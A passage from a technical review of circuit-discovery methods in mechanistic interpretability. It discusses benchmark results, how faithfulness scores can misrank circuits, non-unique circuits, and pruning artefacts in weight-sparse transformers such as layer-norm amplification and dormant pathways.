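| EAP-IG (inputs), private | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid beats both baselines on IOI, though activation patching had already reached 2.39 on GPT-2 small's private set. Its small gain on multiple choice becomes a loss when compared with the private baseline. Improved edge selection does not beat the private baseline in these three columns, but it does on Llama-3.1's IOI task, with 2.39 against 2.04. On CMD, most entries were within about 0.01 of the best baseline. The main exceptions were much worse, such as improved edge selection on Llama-3.1's multiple-choice task, which scored 0.45 where plain EAP scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner.

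These gains are little evidence that the methods are better at uncovering mechanisms. Averaging several sets of scores reduces noise, and an improved selection step makes better use of the same scores, but neither shows what any component does. The clearest improvements were in CPR, where a higher score means that circuits favour the right answer more strongly, often more than the full model does. None of the entries has a result on the model with the known circuit, which could have shown whether the new methods were also better at finding the right edges.

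The unstable edges are more informative. An edge whose average effect changes sign between samples of prompts may have an effect too small to measure, or it may help on some prompts and harm on others. In the second case, the model processes prompts from the same task differently, and removing the edge would make the circuit simpler but less complete. Arad and colleagues suggest that the filter acts as regularisation by suppressing strong but inconsistent effects, and they call for comparisons on more finely divided sets of prompts.

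### Fixed choices and narrow targets

A shared benchmark makes results comparable, which they were not across the earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed. MIB fixes the prompts, replacement values, output measure and circuit sizes, so researchers can no longer choose whichever combination favours a new method. Its private test set limits the benefit of repeated tuning on the public one.

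But fixing these choices also gives every method the same narrow target. Mueller and colleagues warn in a footnote that studying the same tasks can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions, where methods improve on those tasks but not in general. They included multiple choice and ARC partly because few or no circuit studies had used them, and say that new models and tasks could confirm whether earlier progress was real. In the shared task, however, all three teams submitted results for IOI on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, but only one submitted any for ARC.

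The private test set protects against only part of this risk. Its prompts are new, but it uses the same replacement, output measure and kinds of counterfactual, so a method tuned to those choices would keep its advantage there.

When Arad and colleagues published their findings in November 2025, the leaderboard was still open to new entries. It ranks methods separately by CPR and by CMD. It shows both a plain average and an average of results mapped to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps a task with very large scores from dominating.

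Researchers also claim top results in their own papers. Edin and colleagues report the best average CPR for GIM, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB. GIM's published comparison omits RelP and uses the public test set, so it does not show which method is better or whether GIM's lead would hold on the private prompts.

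## Whether the score picks the better of two circuits

A leaderboard ranks methods on the assumption that a better score means a better circuit. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing circuits of equal size, and found that one circuit can get a higher faithfulness score than another that reproduces the full model's behaviour better. How often this happens, and how much worse the higher-scoring circuit is, depends heavily on the replacement values.

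### Two numbers for each circuit

Geng and colleagues give each circuit a faithfulness score F, which is the KL divergence from the full model with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. They average it over 100 validation prompts. On 100 separate test prompts they measure Q, the percentage of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other, a pair counts as misranked when

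Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Suppose one circuit agrees with the model on 97% of answers and has a divergence of 0.30, while another agrees on 94% and has a divergence of 0.25. The second circuit scores higher, but choosing it would lose three percentage points of agreement.

F can use resampling, averages or zeros as replacements. Q always uses resampling, with activations from three other prompts for each test prompt.

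The comparison covers fourteen tasks. Four have reference circuits that people found by hand in trained language models: IOI (963 edges), Greater-Than (235 edges), Docstring (24 edges) and Acronym (8 attention heads). In the Acronym task, GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym. The other ten tasks come from InterpBench, whose small models have built-in circuits. On Greater-Than, Q counts valid year endings instead of agreement with the model.

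### Edited reference circuits

To test the score without any search, Geng and colleagues replaced some of each reference circuit's components with the same number from outside it. They replaced either one component or between 5% and 75% of the circuit, and made 30 random versions at each level. For IOI, this gave 180 edited circuits and 16,110 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that KL divergence misranked, with the average loss of Q in percentage points in brackets.

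| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 (2.8) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |

The better circuit usually scored higher under resampling ablation. Under zero ablation, the score picked the better circuit on Greater-Than less often than chance, and the average loss was 25.5 points.

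However, only the resampling column uses the same kind of replacement for F and Q. The other two columns show that replacing with zeros or averages ranks circuits differently from resampling, but not which ranking is right. In X-Proportion, the compiled model described earlier, zero ablation and resampling require different circuits, and each is correct for its own version of the task. If Q had used zeros, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

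The right circuit is known for InterpBench's models, so this check doesn't rest on Q alone. On task 93, the built-in circuit agrees with the model on 99.9% of answers, while 30 circuits with three-quarters of its edges swapped agree on only 11% on average. All 30 scored higher than the built-in circuit under zero ablation, and none did under resampling. Across the ten tasks, resampling misranked only 50 of 1,769 comparisons between a built-in circuit and an edited one, and none of those errors meant a loss of five points or more. This supports resampling over zero ablation for these models, although InterpBench's training also defines the built-in circuits by swapping activations between inputs, which favours resampling.

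A score that correctly ranks the built-in circuit against other circuits can still misrank those others against each other. On task 97, KL divergence with resampling misranked none of the comparisons with the built-in circuit, but it misranked 4.5% of the pairs of edited circuits, with an average loss of almost 12 points.

The number of edges changed does not predict how often the score misranks circuits. On IOI with averages, the score misranked 2 of 30 circuits against the reference when one edge was swapped, 25 of 30 when 5% of the edges were different, and none when 50% were different.

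### Circuits from real searches

Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that trains an edge mask. They ran each method 30 times per task, each time on 100 new prompts separate from the validation and test prompts. This gave 1,680 circuits, each the same size as the reference for its task. The table compares circuits from the same method, scored by KL divergence with resampling. Losses are in percentage points.

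| Method | Misranked, language models | Average loss | Misranked, InterpBench | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

Misranking is more common here than among the edited circuits, but the losses are small. The median loss on the four language-model tasks is 0.67 points. On a task like IOI, each circuit gives 300 answers (100 test prompts with three replacements each), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Some of these pairs might swap places on another set of test prompts. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs have a loss of five points or more.

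The rates also include tied pairs in the denominator. About 15% of the language-model pairs have the same Q, so no score could misrank them. Among the remaining pairs, KL divergence misranked 21% with resampling, 33% with averages and 49% with zeros. With zeros, the score was therefore barely better than chance at choosing between these circuits by their behaviour under resampling.

A researcher would usually run several searches and keep the circuit with the highest score. That circuit could be close to the best available even if the score often misorders the others, so a pairwise rate does not directly measure how much the researcher loses by relying on the score. Each circuit also appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

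### Other output measures

Changing the output measure does not remove the problem. The table gives the percentage of pairs misranked on the four language-model tasks, with all four search methods combined.

| Measure | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| Logit difference | 16.4 | 27.0 | 38.2 |
| Probability difference | 17.6 | 30.4 | 39.9 |

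The overall error rates are similar, but the measures misrank different pairs. All three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and KL divergence alone did so in another 1,709. On InterpBench with resampling, logit difference misranked 21.7% of pairs, compared with 8.7% for KL divergence and 7.4% for probability difference.

The differences are larger on individual tasks. On Greater-Than with zeros, logit difference misranked 25% of the pairs of edited circuits, while KL divergence misranked 53.4%. On IOI with zeros, logit difference did worse, misranking 79% of pairs compared with 19.5% for KL divergence. On Docstring with resampling, probability difference misranked 53% and KL divergence 5.6%.

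Part of this comes from how Geng and colleagues define the two difference scores. Both reward a circuit for favouring the correct answer, while Q usually rewards agreement with the model. A circuit that corrects the model's mistakes can therefore do better on logit difference and worse on Q.

### Answer agreement as the standard

KL divergence and answer agreement can disagree without either being wrong, as the two changes in probability described earlier show. Suppose circuit A lowers the probability of the model's answer from 99% to 60% on every prompt, while circuit B matches the model except on three of 100 prompts, where the probability falls from 52% to 48% and the answer flips. With two possible answers, A has a Q of 100% and an average divergence of 0.46, and B has a Q of 97% and a divergence of about 0.0001. The pair counts as misranked because divergence favors B while Q favors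 A, although B is arguably the better description of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two criteria need not agree, and argue that what matters is whether the losses are substantial. By that test, their results for zeros are stronger than those for resampling.

Geng and colleagues note that Q also measures behaviour under ablation, not the mechanism itself. They support Q by showing that it generally falls as they replace more of a reference circuit. On IOI, it falls from 99% for the reference circuit to 48% when 75% of the edges are replaced. But on InterpBench's task 111, circuits with 75% of their edges replaced still agree with the model on 90% of answers, compared with 97% for the built-in circuit.

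A more serious problem is that this definition of a misranking can count a preference for the known circuit as an error, so it cannot test whether the score finds the mechanism. In the search results for three InterpBench tasks, every circuit found by EAP-IG had a higher Q than the built-in circuit. With zeros, KL divergence ranked the built-in circuit higher in all 85 of these comparisons, so all 85 count as misrankings, although KL divergence may have preferred the built-in circuit for the wrong reason.

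The comparison is somewhat unfair to the built-in circuits. To run these circuits with edge ablation, Geng and colleagues kept every edge leaving each circuit node, which increased the number of edges from 30 to 587 on one task. Some of those edges may be unnecessary, while a search can pick the same number of edges based on what improves the output.

The docstring task poses a different problem because the circuits being compared all fail to reproduce most of the model's answers. The reference circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of answers, and the circuits from the four searches average between 28% and 37%. Under resampling, this task supplies nearly a third of the misranked pairs of language-model circuits from real searches.

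### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion, their term for the change an ablation makes to the inputs of components inside the circuit. If two circuits depend to different degrees on signals from outside, the ablation can harm one more than the other.

Suppose a head in circuit A passes on the right name only if its total input is at least 5. In the full model, it gets 4 from inside the circuit and a steady 2 from outside. Replacing the outside input with zero leaves a total of 4, so the head stops working. Circuit B follows the model less closely but does not need the outside input, so it scores higher. If the 2 were restored, circuit A would score higher.

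The repair experiment tests this explanation on 100 misranked pairs from the real searches. Each pair had to be misranked on both the validation and the test prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. The average loss was 3.36 points. Half of the pairs used resampling, a quarter used averages and a quarter used zeros.

For each pair, Geng and colleagues grouped the excluded edges by the node that receives them. They then did the following:

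1. Choose a random 80% of the groups and give those edges the signals they carry in the full model on the same prompt. Leave both circuits and all other replacements unchanged.
2. Check whether the better circuit now has the higher score on the validation prompts. Try ten random choices in all.
3. Repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, choosing from within the first successful set where there is one.
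4. Test every successful set on the test prompts.

In 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 resampling cases, at least one set reversed the ranking on both groups of prompts. In 60 cases, a set at the 5% level was enough, typically with one receiving node and 17 edges. The circuits do not change, so a small part of the replaced signals can decide which circuit scores higher.

This result does not show that restoring signals favours the better circuit, because each case allowed up to 50 attempts and needed only one success. If each restoration had an independent 10% chance of reversing any ranking, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. Checking the reversal on test prompts shows that it is not specific to the validation prompts, but a restoration that reverses rankings indiscriminately could also pass that check.

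Geng and colleagues did not run the same search on correctly ranked pairs as a control. If the search could make the worse circuit score higher in 96 of 100 such pairs, the repairs would show only that rankings are fragile. The researchers say in their appendix that they ran no matched random controls and did not test whether the location of the restored signals matters.

Some repairs also move the score away from the known mechanism. In at least four of the 96, the circuit built into the InterpBench model scored higher than the other circuit before the repair. Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnostic rather than a new way to score circuits, because the restored signals can contain information that the circuit would not compute itself.

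### Many circuits with a perfect score

Two circuits sometimes tie on both criteria. On six of the InterpBench tasks, 30 runs of EAP-IG produced 30 different circuits of the same size, with an average agreement of 100%. Such results raise the question of whether a behaviour has a unique circuit.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One network uses two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For each circuit, they removed everything else in the network and checked whether the circuit alone still gave the right outputs. They found 85 circuits that made no errors.

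They then looked for logic gates that fit the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. Different interpretations are possible because different steps can produce the same result. For example, both of these formulas compute XOR:

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations (combinations of circuit and interpretation) rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates.

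They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, combining it with each of these gives at least 3,209 valid circuits for the whole network.

These counts overstate the number of rival mechanisms. Many of the circuits may consist of a smaller working circuit plus edges that do nothing. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so reproducing its output is a much weaker requirement than matching a language model's probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Choosing the sparsest circuit would reduce the number, but Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one explanation.

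They also question whether a circuit needs to be unique. Any circuit that works is enough for predicting or controlling a model's output, but someone who wants to know which steps the model performs has to choose between circuits that describe different steps. If both circuits have perfect scores, the score does not help with that choice.

### Changing the sample

In larger models, researchers cannot list every circuit, but they can repeat a search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP-IG on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original set and allows repeats.

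| Change to the data | Average overlap | Answers that differ from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, reusing the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the edges are sensitive to which prompts are in the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more stable. But they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the averages cover different sets of tasks, which may partly explain the differences.

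They trace some of the instability to variation in each edge's effect from prompt to prompt. When they measured these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, by replacing each edge, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. When a search keeps only the top edges, small changes in their average effects can change which circuit it finds.

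The search settings also affect which circuit is found. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven configurations gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19–20% of prompts. Two of these circuits, with 28 and 10 edges, shared only three. But on IOI, all seven configurations gave circuits that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. These circuits are so poor that the differences among them give little evidence about whether several good circuits exist.

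Méloux and colleagues separate two explanations for unstable results. The data may not determine a unique circuit, even with unlimited prompts, or the estimates may contain noise that better methods could reduce. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They suggest reporting the overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

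Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that at least some of the instability comes from the estimates. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change by its average slope along the path between the two prompts. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step:

CEAP score = Σ (slope at step k) · (change in the edge's value during step k)

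EAP-IG and CEAP differ when the edge's value changes unevenly along the path. In the earlier saturation example, the edge's value goes from 0 to 3, and the logit difference rises with a slope of 4 until it reaches its maximum of 4. Suppose the value stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises steadily in the second. The slope is then 4 for two-thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, an average of 8/3. EAP-IG multiplies this average by the total change of 3 and gives 8, twice the true effect. CEAP counts the slope only while the value is changing and gives the correct 4.

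Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and repeated the searches on each sample in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The circuits CEAP found overlapped more across samples than those EAP-IG found, or about as much, and were comparably faithful.

Better estimates did not remove the differences between prompt templates. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits for single prompts fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with almost no overlap between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so it may be impossible to find one circuit for the whole task.

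*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a reason to be cautious about that step. Its copying circuits had different edges but worked on one another's inputs, and a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same result. These results suggest that a search samples from a set of interchangeable circuits. The differences between circuits were visible only when the test kept just the selected edges. Keeping every edge out of each sending node hid the differences and raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

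The study suggests repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This can remove edges that one run selected by chance, but it assumes that the runs sample the same mechanism. If the model uses different circuits for two templates, the edges those circuits share may not be enough to perform the task on either template.

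## High-scoring circuits that compute differently from the model

To learn whether a circuit computes its answer the way the full model does, researchers have to compare what a node does in the circuit with what it does in the full model. Comparing circuits' scores or edges is not enough. Comparing nodes is difficult in an ordinary language model, where a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The most direct evidence comes from a type of transformer that researchers at OpenAI designed to be easier to interpret.

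### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

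The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than the attention heads and MLP layers used as nodes in earlier work. Each node is a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads one number from the residual stream or writes one to it. Each edge is a single nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they pruned the model down to a small circuit, using a trained mask over the nodes:

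1. Give every node a trainable number. Keep the node if the number is positive and remove it otherwise.
2. Replace the activation of each removed node with its average over the training text, at every token position.
3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the correct answers plus a penalty for each node kept. An on/off switch has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
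4. Choose the number of nodes that gives a loss of 0.15, at which the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.
5. Fit a scale and a shift for the final logits, because pruned models are often too confident or not confident enough.

The search for good settings used 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task. The jobs all targeted performance on the correct answers rather than agreement with the full model.

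At the same loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary (dense) models of similar ability. The string circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, which determines which mark comes next.

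Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits matter to the full model by removing only each circuit's nodes, and performance collapsed. They also used one circuit to predict new mistakes. This circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and the errors tracked the activation of the node that stores the average.

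This is good evidence for the bracket circuit, because the search did not use the long lists. However, dense models of similar ability also failed on them, so long lists may be hard for other reasons too. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose ones that looked simple. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. They judged circuits across the full set of tasks mainly by size.

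### A nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on a smaller scale for the Anthropic Fellows Program and published the results in February 2026. The models had two layers, and the sparse ones had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. Drori trained them on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks:

- Pronouns: "when leo ran to the beach," should continue with "he".
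- Simplified IOI: "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him", the pronoun for the first person.
- Question marks: the model decides whether a short sentence ends with a question mark or a full stop.

The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the pronoun and IOI tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on the question mark task. The circuits also looked readable.

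Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the right answer after a male name was "is" and the right answer after a female name was "when". For example, "when rita went to the woods," should be followed by "when". A model wouldn't learn to do this from stories, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

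A faithfulness score that compared this circuit with the full model would be poor, because the two give different answers. But the experiment shows that deleting nodes can produce a behaviour the model does not have, so a low loss on a real task is weaker evidence that the model works in the same way as the circuit. It does not show that circuits for real tasks are wrong. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, as Drori notes, since the real task needed only a third as many nodes.

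### Changed attention and changed roles

In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the query or key nodes that determine where the head attends, so the head attends equally to every token there.

The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words. In a prompt of seven tokens, each token gets a weight of 1/7, but only the name contributes much. The circuit correctly shows that this head carries the name's gender to the end of the sentence, but it leaves out how the head selects the name, which is a crucial part of the full model's computation. This would mislead a reader into thinking that no selection takes place.

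Other nodes changed what they respond to. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, layer 0 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI, attention output in layer 1 | At the last token, positive only if the first name is female | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Question marks, MLP output in layer 1 | Negative on questions, about zero elsewhere | Does not distinguish questions from statements |

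The layer 0 node is the mildest case because its value is higher for male names than for female names in both runs, so later nodes could use it to distinguish gender in either run. The other two nodes distinguish between prompts in the circuit in a way they do not in the full model, so a description of their role in the circuit is false of the model.

Pruning can change what a node computes without changing any weight, because a node's activation depends on everything that feeds into it. Suppose a node receives 1 for a female name and −1 for a male name from one source, and the opposite from another. In the full model the two inputs cancel and the node is always 0. If the search removes one source, the node becomes a gender detector. Drori did not trace the causes of the changes, so this is only one possible explanation.

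These comparisons also show a weakness of checking a circuit by reading it. Drori's readable IOI explanation used activations from the pruned model. It gave a coherent account of how the circuit finds the first person's gender, but it included nodes that behave differently in the full model. An analyst who looked only at the circuit would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

### Two rules that fit the same prompts

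For the IOI task, Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two people have different genders. On these prompts, a circuit gives the same answer whether it chooses the pronoun that matches the first name, which is the correct rule, or the pronoun that does not match the second name.

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Oppose the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
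| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The sparse model that Drori used for this test correctly answers 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts. It must rely mostly on the correct rule, since the other rule is always wrong on same-gender prompts.

Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. When Drori tested these 77 circuits on same-gender prompts, many gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero because they followed only the wrong rule. All the runs used the same task and settings, so the random seed alone determined which rule a circuit followed.

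The bad circuits arise partly because the search fit them to a narrow template, and adding same-gender prompts to the search would probably remove many of them. But the full model was not restricted to that template. Although the search had access to the model's weights, it still often returned a rule that the model does not mainly use.

The wrong rule may exist in the model as a minor influence. If the correct rule adds 2 to the logit difference and the wrong one adds 0.5, the total is 2.5 on opposite-gender prompts and 1.5 on same-gender prompts, where the rules conflict. That would fit the drop from 89% to 81%. In that case, pruning would have kept a real but secondary mechanism and removed the main one. Alternatively, the wrong rule may work only because pruning removed other nodes. Drori's results do not show which happened.

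### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Drori also found a way in which a small circuit can reach a low loss with only a fraction of the model's evidence for an answer. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. This step, called layer normalisation or layer norm, keeps activations on a steady scale. In a pruned model it has a side effect:

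1. The full model has many nodes that each add a little evidence for the right answer, along with many nodes that write other things.
2. Pruning removes most of both, so the residual stream shrinks.
3. Layer norm divides by the new, smaller size, which multiplies whatever is left.
4. The small amount of evidence in the circuit therefore has a large effect on the logits.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 20 nodes each contribute 0.5 to the signal for the right answer, the residual stream has a size of 20, and the logit difference is 10 times the signal divided by that size. The loss is for a choice between two answers.

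| Run | Signal | Size used for scaling | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 20 nodes | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Circuit of 2 nodes | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 2 nodes, scale frozen | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 8 nodes, scale frozen | 4 | 20 | 2 | 0.13 |

The two-node circuit matches the full model exactly with a tenth of the model's signal. If the experimenter divides by the full model's size instead, the same circuit still favours the right answer but is far above the 0.15 threshold. Getting below the threshold then takes eight nodes.

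Drori tested this by storing the full model's layer norm scales on each batch of prompts and using them in the pruned model. As expected, circuits needed to be much larger to reach the same loss. GIM, the corrected gradient method described earlier, also holds these scales constant when it estimates each edge's importance, for the same reason.

But freezing the scales did not reliably produce better circuits. Circuits found with frozen scales did better on same-gender prompts than ordinary ones in the larger of two models but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the smaller one. One possible explanation is luck in the pruning settings, because Drori searched for the best settings once for each model and then used them in all 100 runs. Drori still considers freezing right in principle, but not a complete solution.

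The logit scale that Gao and colleagues fit after pruning could have a similar effect. Multiplying the logits by 10 would turn a difference of 0.5 into 5 without adding any evidence. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether fitting this scale is justified in general.

### What the critique covers

In the original work, Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with averages, but Drori used zeros for most of the project because they usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages may have produced more faithful circuits, though a circuit for the simple pronoun task would then have had about 100 nodes. The trade-off between size and loss thus influenced the choice of ablation as well as the choice of nodes, which is the kind of over-optimisation Drori warns against.

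Setting removed nodes to zero may also strengthen the layer norm effect, because a zeroed node adds nothing to the residual stream, while a node set to its average usually adds something. Repeating the tests with averages, especially the comparison of node roles, would be useful. Until then, the evidence applies more directly to pruning with zeros than to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published.

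A commenter on the post, who seems to be from the original team because they compare the results with "our experiments", called the evidence on attention patterns and node roles very clear. The commenter was surprised by the result for zeros, having generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, but did not dispute the central findings.

Gao and colleagues had already written that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would need something like causal scrubbing. In their early attempts, circuits that survived replacement with values drawn from ordinary training text were much harder to find. They still defend using averages, arguing that activations that never occur naturally should damage performance far more often than they improve it, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

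That argument holds for a typical set of removed nodes. But a search tries many sets and keeps those that perform well, so its result can include rare cases in which the replacements help.

They also raise a reasonable objection to counterfactual prompts. In one of their tasks, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each prompt and its counterfactual use the same variable name, so activations from the counterfactual preserve the name, and a circuit can leave out the nodes that copy it. Replacing activations with their averages over all the training text removes the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes.

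*Sparse Transformer* (2026) finds that removing a circuit does not always remove the behaviour. It reports circuits for 16 story prompts in another sparse model. With 20 neurons each, the circuits reproduced the target word's probability almost perfectly on average, and 14 of the 16 reached at least 95% of it. Removing the circuit reduced the word's probability to 12% of its original value for the median prompt, but to 20% or less for only 11 of the 16. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, which indicates that other pathways support the same word.

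Drori also tried a different check, but the results were inconclusive. Drori removed nodes from the model one at a time, listed the 20 or so whose removal raised the loss most, and counted how many were in the circuit. Every circuit did badly, but the missing nodes often had activations with no clear meaning. Drori suspects that these nodes mainly act like a constant that keeps other activations in their normal range. A circuit that leaves them out may still describe how the model chooses the answer.

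The critique covers one pruning method, tiny models and three simple tasks, and Drori states that it shows a flaw in the pruning algorithm and has little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides separate evidence in favour of sparse training. It examines single weights instead of pruned circuits, using Gao and colleagues' coding model and a pair of models from Drori. It finds that people can identify the meaning of a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, which is not true of dense models. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable systems.

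### Working subnetworks in random networks

Earlier work on image recognition, which Drori cites, makes the result on the nonsense task less surprising. Researchers got good performance from a network with random weights by choosing which parts to keep. Since the weights were untrained, all the information about the task was in that choice of parts, the mask.

This is possible because the number of subsets is so large. A set of 20 random numbers between −1 and 1 has about a million subsets, and the sum of each lies between −20 and 20, usually close to zero. For almost any target in the middle of that range, some subset will have a sum very near it. A network with thousands of nodes has far more subsets, and gradient descent can search them efficiently.

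The result differs from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that would learn well if trained on their own. In the image experiments, selecting a subnetwork was enough without training its weights, as it is in circuit discovery.

Circuits in trained models are not necessarily artefacts. These models contain real mechanisms, and keeping one is often the easiest way to get a low loss. Conmy and colleagues' tests on reset networks partly showed how much of a circuit's performance comes from the model and how much from the selection, for earlier search methods. Drori's comparison of 10 and 30 nodes is a similar test for weight-sparse models.

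### Dormant pathways

Experiments that change activations can mislead researchers in a related way, even when they don't remove most of the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied activation patching along a single direction, which may combine many neurons. The experimenter replaces only the activation's component in that direction, using the component from another prompt. The output can then change as it would with the other prompt even if the model doesn't store the relevant information in that direction.

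A model with three neurons shows why this can be wrong. Neurons 1 and 3 both equal the input, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2, so neuron 1 has no effect on it. An experimenter runs the model on an input of 1 and patches the activation along the direction that weights neurons 1 and 2 equally, using the value from a run on an input of −1.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
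|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other input | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patched | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The sum of neurons 1 and 2 is 1 in the original run and −1 in the other, so the patch lowers both neurons by 1. The output becomes −1, as if the input had changed. But in normal runs, all the information reaches the output through neuron 3, which the patch did not change. The patch combined a neuron that carries the information but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but normally carries no information. Makelov and colleagues called the route through the latter a dormant pathway, and they found such illusions in language models on IOI and factual recall.

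The fitted constants that opened a silent ReLU path in an earlier example had the same effect. Pruning can also do this without inserting any chosen values, because removing nodes changes the remaining nodes' inputs. In Drori's IOI circuit, the attention output node does not depend on the first name in the full model but does after pruning, and the circuit uses this dependence to produce the answer. In each case, an experimenter optimises an intervention for its effect on the output, which may create a route that the model does not normally use.

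### Trained replacements

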